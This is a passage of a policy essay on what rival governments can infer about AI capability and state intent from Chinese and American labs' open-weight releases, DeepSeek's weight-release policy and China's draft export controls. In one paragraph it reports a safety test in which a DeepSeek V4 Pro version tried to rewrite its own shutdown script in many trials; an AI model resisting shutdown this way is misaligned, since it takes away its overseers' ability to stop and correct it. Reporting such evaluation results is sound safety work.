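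Other companies in the same country may be able to build a model similar to the one released. In China, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba all build strong models, so the government loses little if a rival learns to counter one of them. By Green and Long's reasoning, it would let companies publish general-purpose models that several of them could make, but would want to keep back a model with an unusual lead in hacking or a training method that nobody else had discovered. Companies concerned only with sales would often do much the same, because they would publish whatever competitors had already matched. This pattern of releases would therefore not prove that a government had planned it.

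A company that wants only to impress a rival state can do so without giving away the model's weights. For example, it can publish the model's proof of an open conjecture or let outsiders test the model on the company's servers.

### When silence looks like weakness

A rival may also learn from what a company does not publish. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom concluded, in separate papers in 1981, that a buyer should assume the worst about a seller's goods if the seller could prove their quality but chooses not to.

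Suppose a foreign laboratory's best model is at one of four equally likely levels of strength, from 1 (weakest) to 4 (strongest), and the laboratory can prove the level without any drawback. It wants to look as strong as possible. If laboratories at every level stayed silent, a government would assume the average, 2.5, so a laboratory at level 3 or 4 would do better by proving its level. Once laboratories at those levels do so, the government should assume that a silent laboratory is at level 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5. A laboratory at level 2 then proves its level as well. Only a laboratory at level 1 has nothing to gain from doing so, and the government can conclude that a silent laboratory is at level 1.

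If disclosure is costly, this process stops partway. Let the proof cost 1.2, measured in the same units. A laboratory at level 4 still gains by disclosing, since 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 is better than 2.5. The silent laboratories then have an average of

(1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2

and a laboratory at level 3 would be left with only 1.8 if it disclosed. It stays silent, and a government that sees no disclosure can rule out only level 4.

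The same numbers allow another stable outcome. If the government expects laboratories at levels 3 and 4 to disclose, it will estimate a silent laboratory's level at 1.5, so a laboratory at level 3 will prefer to disclose and end up with 1.8. The meaning of silence therefore depends partly on what the receiver expects. Chinese start-ups have published their flagship models so regularly that people notice when one is withheld. OpenAI has kept its best models closed for years, so nobody draws any conclusion when it does so again.

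### Why the argument is weaker for weights

In the example, a laboratory proves its exact level, but published weights prove only a minimum, because a laboratory at level 4 can publish a level 2 model. An AI company has a reason to hold back its best model, since publishing it means giving away the product that earns the most. Grossman and Milgrom would advise a sceptical buyer to treat level 2 as the laboratory's best, because it would have proved more if it could, but this is bad advice about AI companies. A government that followed it would have mistaken OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025 for the company's best, when anyone could buy access to better ones.

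The argument also assumes that the receiver knows the sender has something to disclose. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, dropped this assumption in 1985. Investors often can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has received no news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent without revealing that he has any.

A rival government is in the same position when it doesn't know whether a reserve model exists. Suppose there is an even chance that a laboratory has finished its next model. If it has, the model is equally likely to be at any of the four levels, and the laboratory can prove the level for free. If it hasn't, it has no way to prove that, and the model will turn out at 2.5 on average. Laboratories at levels 3 and 4 disclose, those at levels 1 and 2 do not, and the government should value a silent laboratory at about 2.17:

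(0.5 × 2.5 + 0.125 × 1 + 0.125 × 2) / 0.75 ≈ 2.17

A laboratory at level 2 would now lose by disclosing, even though disclosure itself requires no sacrifice, because it does better if the government thinks it might still be training. A laboratory that says nothing about a successor may therefore have had a disappointing training run or not have finished one. If disclosure does require a sacrifice, such as giving the model away as proof, a silent laboratory may also have a strong model in reserve.

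These calculations all assume that the laboratory wants to look strong. A laboratory can't publish a stronger model than it has, but it can publish a weaker one, so published weights can't expose a laboratory that wants to look weak. A laboratory at level 4 can publish a level 1 model and say that it has nothing better. A laboratory that really is at level 1 can do the same, and has no way to prove that it is telling the truth.

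Whether a state would want to look weak depends on how its rival would respond. In *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games*, Paarporn and Brown (2022) modelled a contest between a player whose resources may be high or low and an opponent who doesn't know which. The player sends a signal about its strength, the opponent decides how much to invest, and the two then compete over several battlefields. The best signalling policy is the one most likely to persuade the opponent not to compete, and in some cases it nearly doubles the player's result. Paarporn and Brown assume that a strong player never signals weakness, on the grounds that a competitor would not want to look weaker than it is, but they report that their computations without this assumption point to the same best policy.

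Their formulas nevertheless suggest when a player would gain from being underestimated. If the prize is worth 1, each unit of resources costs the opponent 0.6, and the opponent knows the player's strength A, then the opponent's best investment is √(A/1.2) when A is below about 0.83 and zero above that. The opponent invests 0.65 against a strength of 0.5, 0.82 against 0.8, and nothing against 1.2. A show of strength that falls short of the threshold therefore makes the opponent invest more.

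Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give up on AI after seeing the other side's latest model. A display of strength by one would probably provoke the other to invest more, so each government probably has some reason to hide what its laboratories can do. But the laboratories want to impress investors, customers and recruits, so looking weak would cost them money.

### What Chinese companies have held back

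From 2025, Alibaba published many smaller Qwen models but kept its largest ones, the Max series, closed and sold access to them through its cloud service. In August 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. While the Max series was closed, Alibaba's published models were a poor guide to the best it could build. But the company did not hide its better models, and a rival government could buy access and test them, within the usual limits of testing through an interface.

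Other Chinese companies closed some of their models in the spring of 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reports that Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed and that Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services. ByteDance's and Kuaishou's best video models and Tencent's flagship language models were also closed. Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, although it had published older generations. When a company publishes older models but keeps its newest one closed, a rival can roughly estimate the company's capability by assuming that its best model is a generation ahead of the published one.

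ChinaTalk attributes the change to the companies' need for revenue. It estimates that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese state had spent hundreds of billions on chips but had barely begun to support laboratories, and ChinaTalk thought it very unlikely that the state would pay for open models. In its view, small open models still help companies win foreign customers but don't earn enough to pay for the largest data centres.

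The need for revenue is a good explanation of why the companies closed those models, but it was a poor guide to what they did next. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot Kimi K3 in July, and Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max in August. DeepSeek was also less short of money after raising outside funds in May. An official who saw the spring closures as a national decision to start hiding Chinese capabilities would have had to abandon that theory within four months.

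Competition probably explains Alibaba's reversal better than any change of strategy in Beijing. Once customers could download K3 and GLM-5.2 for free, Alibaba gained less by keeping the Max series closed and risked losing developers to its competitors. Green and Long's reasoning also fits, because a capability is no longer unique when three Chinese companies have it. We could tell the two explanations apart if a company closed a model that competitors had already matched, or published one that was far ahead of them at the time.

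Companies sometimes reveal in passing a model they are holding in reserve, as DeepSeek did when it mentioned R1 in its report on V3. In December 2026 Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The name indicates 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, so it is a small member of a new generation. An analyst can reasonably guess that Alibaba has a larger Qwen4 finished or in training, although the name alone doesn't prove it.

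A company can also hold back an ability while publishing the model. Alibaba and Tencent have announced that they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make open releases safer, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). If they do, the stronger model each company keeps may be an unweakened version of the one it releases. A rival could still use the published version to establish the developer's minimum capability, but the minimum for hacking would be artificially low. The rival could try to restore the ability with further training, which is how Z.ai improved GLM-5.2's hacking skills without changing the base model. Testing the retrained model would come closer to measuring what the developer has than testing the published version alone.

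### Stronger models in American laboratories

Chinese officials face a harder version of the same problem, because American companies have models that they don't offer to the public at all, besides the leading models that they sell as closed services. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest of these could be safely released.

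The Chinese business news service Yicai asked in a headline the next day whether such talk was a warning or marketing. The question is fair, because a company benefits when people believe it is holding back an extraordinary model, and no outsider can run the model to check. But these employees were describing failures to control their own companies' products, which makes marketing a less likely motive. Their account is reasonable evidence that strong unreleased models exist, but much weaker evidence of how strong they are.

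A company that delays a release can still use the finished model in its own research, while a company that delays training does not yet have the model. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. A rival estimating the size of the American reserve should therefore count the two kinds of delay separately, even when the companies give safety as the reason for both.

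Hidden models also make it harder for competitors to slow down together. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a game between two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's AI is more advanced than safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to keep pace with safety research as long as the other does.

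In the basic game each firm can see the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that progress becomes visible only when a firm deploys it, after a fixed delay, and find that restraint is harder to sustain. A firm that secretly races gains a lead before its competitor can respond. If safety research moves at a speed of 0.4 and the delay is six months, the lead is

(1 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.3

which is 0.3 of a year's progress at full speed. Doubling the delay doubles the lead. The game treats hidden progress as harmless and unprofitable until deployment. In reality a laboratory can use an internal model to help build the next one, which would make secret racing more tempting still.

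Fudenberg and Koh have firms in mind but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a state that wanted mutual restraint would have a reason to let its rival learn about its reserve models, even though the same information would make it easier for the rival to catch up. Weights published months after a company finished training them come too late to help much.

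### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy, setting out for the first time when it would withhold a model's weights. The company repeated that it is committed to open weights and does not regard openness itself as a risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy requires separate approval for hosted services and downloadable weights. DeepSeek could therefore approve a model for its app and API but not release the weights.

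DeepSeek makes this separation because the filters on its servers are not included with the weights. Before publishing any model, the company will test it without those filters in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The tests are meant to establish what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for a published model reduce the risk enough. 刘 notes that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that is able to deceive people from one that is also inclined to.

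In a November test commissioned by DeepSeek, Concordia AI found that the provider's filters reduced how often a version of V4 Pro tried to rewrite its own shutdown script, from 40 percent of trials to 12 percent.

DeepSeek assigns each model to a tier by comparing it with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It does this separately in each area, so a model that is mediocre overall could still reach the top tier for hacking. Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describe the conditions:

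| Tier | Strength in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | An analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
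| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Approval by the committee, and an analysis showing a documented margin of safety below the red lines |

The red lines are levels of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. It takes them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines them by the setting in which the model is used, who might misuse it, and what it would enable them to do. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. The committee that decides whether to withhold a model therefore includes people who would lose revenue or prestige from withholding it, although ChinaTechNews reports that the policy also requires the safety evaluators to be independent of the teams that manage releases.

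DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits. It promises a model card (a public description of the model) with every general-purpose release, including a summary of the test results and the reasons for the release decision. But it does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, so outsiders would have to take the company's word that the margin exists.

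Guancha reported on 4 December that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and printed screenshots of the page from both days. Guancha gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct the document, or may have reconsidered it after readers read it as the end of open DeepSeek models. Conclusions drawn from the policy should be tentative, because it may no longer be in force.

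### What the rule would tell a rival

If DeepSeek follows the policy, a model that it hosts but does not publish will tell a rival more than before. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new hosted model has reached the closed frontier in hacking. Without the rule, DeepSeek would withhold the weights 20 percent of the time for commercial reasons, whatever the model's hacking skill, so a decision to withhold would tell the government nothing about that skill. With the rule, suppose it withholds 70 percent of frontier-level models and still 20 percent of the rest. If the weights don't appear, the government should raise its estimate to 60 percent:

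0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.6

In Grossman and Milgrom's work, the receiver takes silence as a sign of weakness, but under a safety rule silence can signal strength. The numbers are invented, and the size of the change depends on how often the company withholds models for other reasons. The change would be small for a company that keeps most of its flagship models closed to protect sales. DeepSeek has a record of publishing its main models, so an exception would be informative.

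A rival learns less from the policy about models that DeepSeek does publish, since the rival can compare the weights with other models itself. But it might learn something about DeepSeek's judgement. If tests showed that a published model matched the closed frontier in hacking, DeepSeek must have convinced itself that there was a margin of safety, measured the model differently, or ignored its own rule. The model card might help the rival tell these explanations apart, but only if DeepSeek described its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

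The policy does not cover a model that DeepSeek keeps entirely to itself, because the company promises a card with each release, and a model that it neither hosts nor publishes is not a release. The rule also gives a company whose next model turned out badly a respectable excuse. It could hint that safety concerns were delaying the model, and outsiders could not easily contradict it. The excuse is much less useful for a hosted model, because anyone can try it and judge its quality.

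The thresholds also move as other companies release models. If Moonshot publishes a stronger open model, a DeepSeek model that was at L2 may fall to L1, and DeepSeek can publish it with fewer conditions. A better closed model from Anthropic could similarly move an L3 model to L2. But when American companies keep their strongest systems off the market, the closed frontier that DeepSeek can measure stays lower, so DeepSeek's models reach it sooner. If DeepSeek withholds a model, that is therefore evidence of how the model compares with what others have made available at the time. To infer how dangerous the model is in absolute terms, a government would first have to work out which models DeepSeek compared it with.

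For now, the strictest tier may rarely constrain DeepSeek. CAISI and AISI both found that the best Chinese open models were several months behind the closed frontier, and a company that far behind will usually reach L2 at most. Such a company gives up little by promising restraint at a level it hasn't reached, so the promise is weak evidence of how it would behave as the leader. The L2 conditions are more demanding in practice, because each new DeepSeek flagship is likely to match the best open model in at least one of the four areas.

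DeepSeek may have written the policy mainly to satisfy European regulators rather than to send Washington a message. The four risk areas closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and DeepSeek has European users to keep. If European regulators were the main audience, a rival state can still use the policy to predict releases, but should be cautious about treating it as a message about restraint between great powers.

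### Commerce, safety or concealment

A company that withholds a model's weights for commercial reasons normally advertises the model, publishes flattering scores and sells access, so a rival can test it without the weights. Alibaba's Max series and Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo, for example, are stronger or newer than the models those companies had released openly, but they were never secret.

Safety is a more plausible reason for restricting models when a company restricts them according to how dangerous they are. A company worried about misuse would probably hold back models that are strong in hacking or biology and publish others of equal commercial value. It might also give outside testers access and report results that embarrass it, as DeepSeek did by commissioning Concordia AI's evaluation. If a company applied its safety rules only to its most profitable models, the commercial explanation would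 be more convincing.

Strategic concealment would leave different traces. The company would not sell the model, announce it or mention it in papers. A rival might notice that a laboratory had far more computing power than its known models and customers could account for, or that well-known researchers had stopped publishing. Each sign has innocent explanations, such as a failed training run. No public evidence shows that a Chinese company has hidden a finished frontier model on behalf of the state, but this is only weak evidence against concealment, because successful concealment wouldn't produce any public evidence.

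Economics is a better reason to doubt that Chinese companies are keeping much stronger models secret. If a new model would double DeepSeek's annualized revenue of roughly $400 million, keeping it secret for six months would lose the company about $200 million in revenue. The state could compensate it, but ChinaTalk found that direct state support for laboratories had hardly begun by the spring. A secret model also loses its advantage quickly when competitors release new ones every few months. And a laboratory short of chips can't easily serve its customers while running a stronger model in private.

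American laboratories have more money and many more chips, so they can more easily keep a strong model for internal use. Beijing therefore has more reason than Washington to suspect that its rival has a large reserve of unreleased capability. A Chinese estimate of American capability based only on the models on sale would probably be too low. Washington should make a smaller correction to its estimates of Chinese capability, mainly for models that are finished but not yet published and for abilities that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent remove before release.

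A company's motive for withholding a model matters less for estimating capability than for judging intent. A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous can still use it to find flaws in foreign software or speed up its own research. If China adopts the export rules it drafted in October 2026, companies there may also withhold models for legal reasons, which would make a missing release even harder to interpret.

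## Whether a company's release speaks for its state

DeepSeek's policy on publishing weights binds only DeepSeek. A rival government usually wants to learn about China, so it has to work out what part the Chinese government played in a release. The release alone cannot show this, because companies often have commercial reasons to publish regardless of what officials think.

### Ordering, approving, tolerating and praising

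A government can order a release, approve it in advance, tolerate it or praise it afterwards.

| Relation | What the government does | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Tells the company to publish | The government expected to gain from the release |
| Approving | Reviews the model and permits publication | It accepted the risks that it reviewed |
| Tolerating | Knows about the release, could stop it and does nothing | It did not think the release was worth stopping |
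| Praising | Welcomes a release that has already happened | It likes the result, or wants some of the credit |

No public evidence shows that Beijing ordered the release of R1, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Such an order would be the best evidence of the government's aims, although a rival state would still have to work out whether Beijing wanted to win customers, weaken American companies or discredit export controls.

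Official praise is easy to observe, but it can be overrated as evidence that a state approved a release. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot opened K3 to users, Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the words "open source and openness" to China's national AI plan of 2017, which predates large language models. Xi's next point was the need for security and control. He would probably have given much the same speech if Moonshot had launched K3 in August, so the speech is weak evidence that he had approved K3.

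The president's praise for openness may matter more for later releases, because an official who blocks one after that praise takes a greater personal risk. Kristy Loke, a contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), writes that Beijing gave openness a larger place in its AI policy after DeepSeek's success, and that articles in the party journal *Qiushi* treated open-source AI as central to China's strength. On this account, the party adopted a policy that companies had already found to work. But Loke also traces Beijing's interest in open innovation to the American sanctions of 2018, so the policy did not come from the companies alone.

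A government can also own part of the company. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in the same collection, reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation reflects expected state support. A state shareholder can hear about launches early and press for changes, so ownership makes it less likely that officials were unaware of a release, but it does not show that they influenced it. Graylin adds that companies planning to expand abroad often resist selling shares to the state because they know foreigners may treat state ownership as a liability.

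### The argument from non-intervention

Webster makes the best short case for inferring Beijing's view of a release without evidence that Beijing ordered it. The Chinese government can stop a company from publishing weights, by legal means or otherwise. It did not stop DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3, so officials did not regard their open distribution as an unacceptable risk.

A company's release is limited evidence of what its government wants, because the government may allow a release that it doesn't want but considers harmless, or one that it dislikes but doesn't think is worth a fight with a successful company.

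The claim that Beijing could have intervened is the strongest part of the argument. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) recounts the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's state planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus declared in August that the deal was off. If the Chinese government can undo the sale of a company that has already left the country, it can presumably stop a company in Beijing from releasing a model.

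Webster also explains why officials might have found the risk acceptable. He doubts that they fear dissidents using open models. The most capable ones can need hardware that costs millions of dollars, and the state already watches the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach people. He thinks hacking is more likely to change officials' minds, but the joint American and British tests in July 2026 placed K3 well behind the leading American models.

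The argument also depends on two assumptions that Webster doesn't state. Officials must have known beforehand what the company would release, and they must have been able and willing to stop it if they thought it too dangerous.

### Inattention, divided agencies and undecided policy

Inattention is a plausible explanation of what happened with R1. Officials knew of DeepSeek, since the premier had invited its founder to a meeting on the day of the release. But Webster thinks many of them probably believed Chinese AI was further behind than R1 showed it to be. They may not have thought the model worth reviewing.

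A lack of warning or time is a poor explanation for why Chinese officials did not stop K3's release. Reuters reported on 7 July that the commerce ministry was discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. The reports did not name Moonshot among the companies at those talks, but K3's weights did not appear until 20 days later, after worldwide press coverage of the launch.

Officials can also watch a release closely without considering how the model could be misused. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt research and in-house use, as The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* explains. Graylin found in 2026 that regulators were still concerned mainly with whether AI-generated content complied with state rules and avoided sensitive topics, and gave much less attention to catastrophic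 misuse. A regulator could therefore have examined K3's answers on Chinese politics closely without considering what a foreign hacker might do with the weights. In that case, Beijing would have allowed the release without assessing its main risk.

Agencies may also disagree. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced China's early AI regulations to mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers, who shaped them through public debate and "bureaucratic wrangling". How much non-intervention reveals about such a government depends on who can block a release. Suppose three agencies each have an independent 60 percent chance of wanting to stop a model. If all three must agree to block it, the model still comes out 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³). If any one can block it, the model comes out only 6 percent of the time (0.4³). A rival that sees a release therefore learns little about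 the agencies' views under the first rule but a good deal under the second.

The remaining possibility is that Beijing is undecided, as Webster thinks it is about its general policy. China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A company that releases a model during this delay may simply be taking advantage of it.

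Webster could fairly reply that nobody can recall published weights, so a ministry that waits for a general policy has in effect decided to allow every model released in the meantime. If officials had been seriously worried about K3, they could have asked Moonshot to hold the weights for a few months while they deliberated. The release is therefore reasonable evidence that they saw no urgent danger in K3, but much weaker evidence of what they would do with a stronger model.

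Company leaders' accounts fit this interpretation. At the July conference in Shanghai, heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government had not pressured them to close their models. They described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business choice. They had a reason to say so whether or not it was true, since foreign customers would be wary of a supplier that took instructions from Beijing. Their statement does not show whether anyone encouraged them to publish.

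What company leaders told Graylin is hard to reconcile with the Reuters report of a few days earlier. Graylin and colleagues offer three explanations: the laboratories had not yet heard about the plans, officials disagreed, or the ministry was considering something narrower than a general move to closed weights. Z.ai took part in the ministry's talks, so the first explanation can't fully explain the conflict unless the leaders who spoke to Graylin came from other companies. The October draft gives some support to the third explanation.

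### From a court roundtable to the ministry

In May 2026 the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open source. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing, a Nankai University scholar, proposed three tiers of control there. Companies would only have to file paperwork for basic, general-purpose technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or be opened only within a tightly limited scope. The court did not adopt the scheme, but by late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the same logic to a general audience.

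The commerce ministry's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai covered similar topics. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes proposals for simple licensing of weaker models and closer control and monitoring of stronger ones, whether open or closed. Officials also discussed harsher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, and whether to treat leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. The talks did not require any company to act.

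### The October draft

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their export catalogue. The edition in force, MOFCOM's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), has a list of technologies that nobody may export and a longer list of those that companies may export subject to restrictions. The draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted one. Twenty-three of these 40 concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

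The proposed bans cover large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and high-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure and core government work. Restrictions would apply to the core technology of any large model that meets one of three conditions, which 荣 lists:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

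The ranking condition leaves officials a lot of discretion, since a model's rank depends on the benchmark used. A model could also stop being subject to the controls if ten others overtake it.

Technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. 荣 works out what this would mean for four well-known models:

| Model | Condition it meets | Weights published? | Position under the draft |
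|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Top ten (it has 1.6 trillion parameters) | Yes | Exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion parameters | No | Restricted |

The exemption leaves the most important case, a new model's first release, unclear. A model is not in the public domain until its developer publishes it, so the first upload of one above the thresholds would presumably count as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry promised "simplified" licensing for open-source exports, while ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the licences as automatic. The difference matters to a rival because officials could refuse a simplified licence, whereas an automatic one would show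 only that the company had applied.

The draft does not cover APIs, websites or apps, so foreigners could keep using Chinese models through them. A government worried mainly about foreign hackers would have some reason to restrict these services too, but one worried about losing technology would not. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) report that people they trust think the proposal may have more to do with preventing sales like that of Manus than with frontier models, and the omission of these services supports that view. Brand and Lambert consider the alarm over the proposal overblown, although they acknowledge that Beijing could later use the same framework to regulate the whole industry.

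The ministry called the draft revision routine and denied that it was aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). China Daily, a state-run newspaper, instead called it a "clear signal" of China's resolve to protect its national security in *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). The ministries can still easily change or drop a draft, so a rival should give it less weight than a rule already in force.

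One such rule took effect immediately, on 16 October. It requires exporters to register certain technology transfers in advance until the final catalogue replaces it.

| Measure | Standing |
|---|---|
| Chen's three tiers | A scholar's proposal |
| Limits discussed with companies in mid-2026 | Reported talks, no rule |
| Thresholds, bans and licences for AI in the revised catalogue | Draft, with public comments due by 15 November 2026 |
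| Registration before certain exports | Binding since 16 October 2026 |
| July 2025 catalogue | Binding, but without the new AI entries |

### The first registrations

第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reports that on 22 October the state media account Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations for open release and overseas licensing. MiniMax confirmed its own registration the next day in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, summarized in 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). A listed company can get into legal trouble for a false notice, so MiniMax's registration is fairly certain. The public evidence for DeepSeek's is weaker because it comes from Yuyuan Tantian, which was trying to reassure readers that the new policy still allowed such releases.

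MiniMax registered several models it had recently published and others it had not yet published. The company evidently believed it had to register before releasing new weights, which is useful evidence about the first-upload problem. Registration also seems to have involved little testing, since some of the unpublished models may not have been finished and the process took a week at most, about as long as the American and British institutes needed for a preliminary assessment of K3's hacking skills alone.

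A rival can infer from registration that the ministry knew about a release, but not that anyone judged the model safe to publish.

The new procedure may still change how companies behave. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), the founder of a start-up that sells to businesses abroad said that smaller companies had previously had to guess where the legal limits lay, and had held back to be safe. Before October, then, a company could have withheld a model because it guessed that officials wanted it to, even if no official had an opinion.

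### What an approved release would reveal

Required approval would make a release more informative because a government that objected to a model would be less likely to let it out by accident. Say an American official gives even odds that Beijing finds a particular release acceptable, and expects an acceptable model to come out 95 percent of the time. How far the release should move the official depends on how often Beijing would let through a model that it would find unacceptable if it considered the matter properly. With K3, divided agencies and unfinished policy might have produced that result 40 percent of the time:

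0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.70

The other cases, also with invented numbers, work the same way:

| Situation | Chance that an unacceptable model comes out anyway | Chance that Beijing finds a released model acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| R1, if few officials were paying attention | 90% | 51% |
| K3, after the ministry's talks | 40% | 70% |
| A later model, after a serious review | 5% | 95% |
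| A later model, with automatic approval | 80% | 54% |

A rival would therefore learn less from formal approval that had no real chance of being refused than from Beijing's toleration of K3. Even one documented refusal would make later approvals more informative, so a rival should look for signs that officials sometimes refuse, such as a company withdrawing an announced release, publishing a weakened version or waiting months for a licence.

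The rival also needs to know what the reviewers examine. If they check only whether a company trained its model on sensitive Chinese data, their approval doesn't show whether Beijing minds foreign criminals having a good hacking tool. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws, so reviewers may have to consider hacking. But anyone can already download GLM-5.3 (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026), and the public-domain exemption would presumably protect it whatever it can do.

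A model below the thresholds would need no licence under the draft's large-model entry, so its release would again show at most that the state tolerated it. Foreign analysts would have to establish whether a model was below the thresholds before treating its release as an act of state. That would be easy for the parameter threshold but much harder for the training-operations threshold.

### AlphaGo and American companies

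Chinese analysts face the same problem with American companies. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built AlphaGo, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Patell and Guest quote Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power and viewed private companies' capabilities as "an extension of state capabilities". They made this connection although the US government had not built AlphaGo and DeepMind was based in London.

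This is defensible as an estimate of capability. Patell and Guest note that a government can buy what its companies build, and that the Pentagon has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But it would be a mistake to infer intent the same way, because Washington's ability to buy a model from Google doesn't show whether it wanted Google to show off AlphaGo. Xiao's finding concerns power, so it doesn't establish that the Chinese researchers also inferred intent, but Patell and Guest warn that rivals may believe companies and government are more closely tied than they are.

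Webster's argument works less well for American open-weight releases, because Washington probably could not have stopped them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not restrict published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang found in August 2026 that nothing had replaced it. When OpenAI published its open-weight models in August 2025, a Chinese official could therefore infer very little from the government's failure to intervene.

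Washington has since shown that it can act against closed models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit their models for 30 days of voluntary testing before release. According to FDD, Anthropic released Fable without doing so, and the Commerce Department responded with the export order that led the company to take Fable and Mythos offline. The department lifted its restrictions after about three weeks of consultations with Anthropic. Fable's first release was therefore a poor guide to what the US government wanted. Beijing had much better reason to treat the second release as approved by Washington, because officials had by then examined the case and dropped their objections.

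## What a release can show about intent

Even if a government reviewed a model carefully before approving its release, a rival would want to know why it approved. The government might have no plans to use AI against anyone, or it might expect to gain customers and influence at little risk. Political scientists who study reassurance look for acts that a peaceful state would take but a hostile state posing as peaceful would not.

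### Cooperation that a hostile state would avoid

The standard theory comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who applied it to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to win Western trust at the end of the Cold War. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe his model as a game between two states, each of which is either benign or hostile and doesn't know the other's type. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

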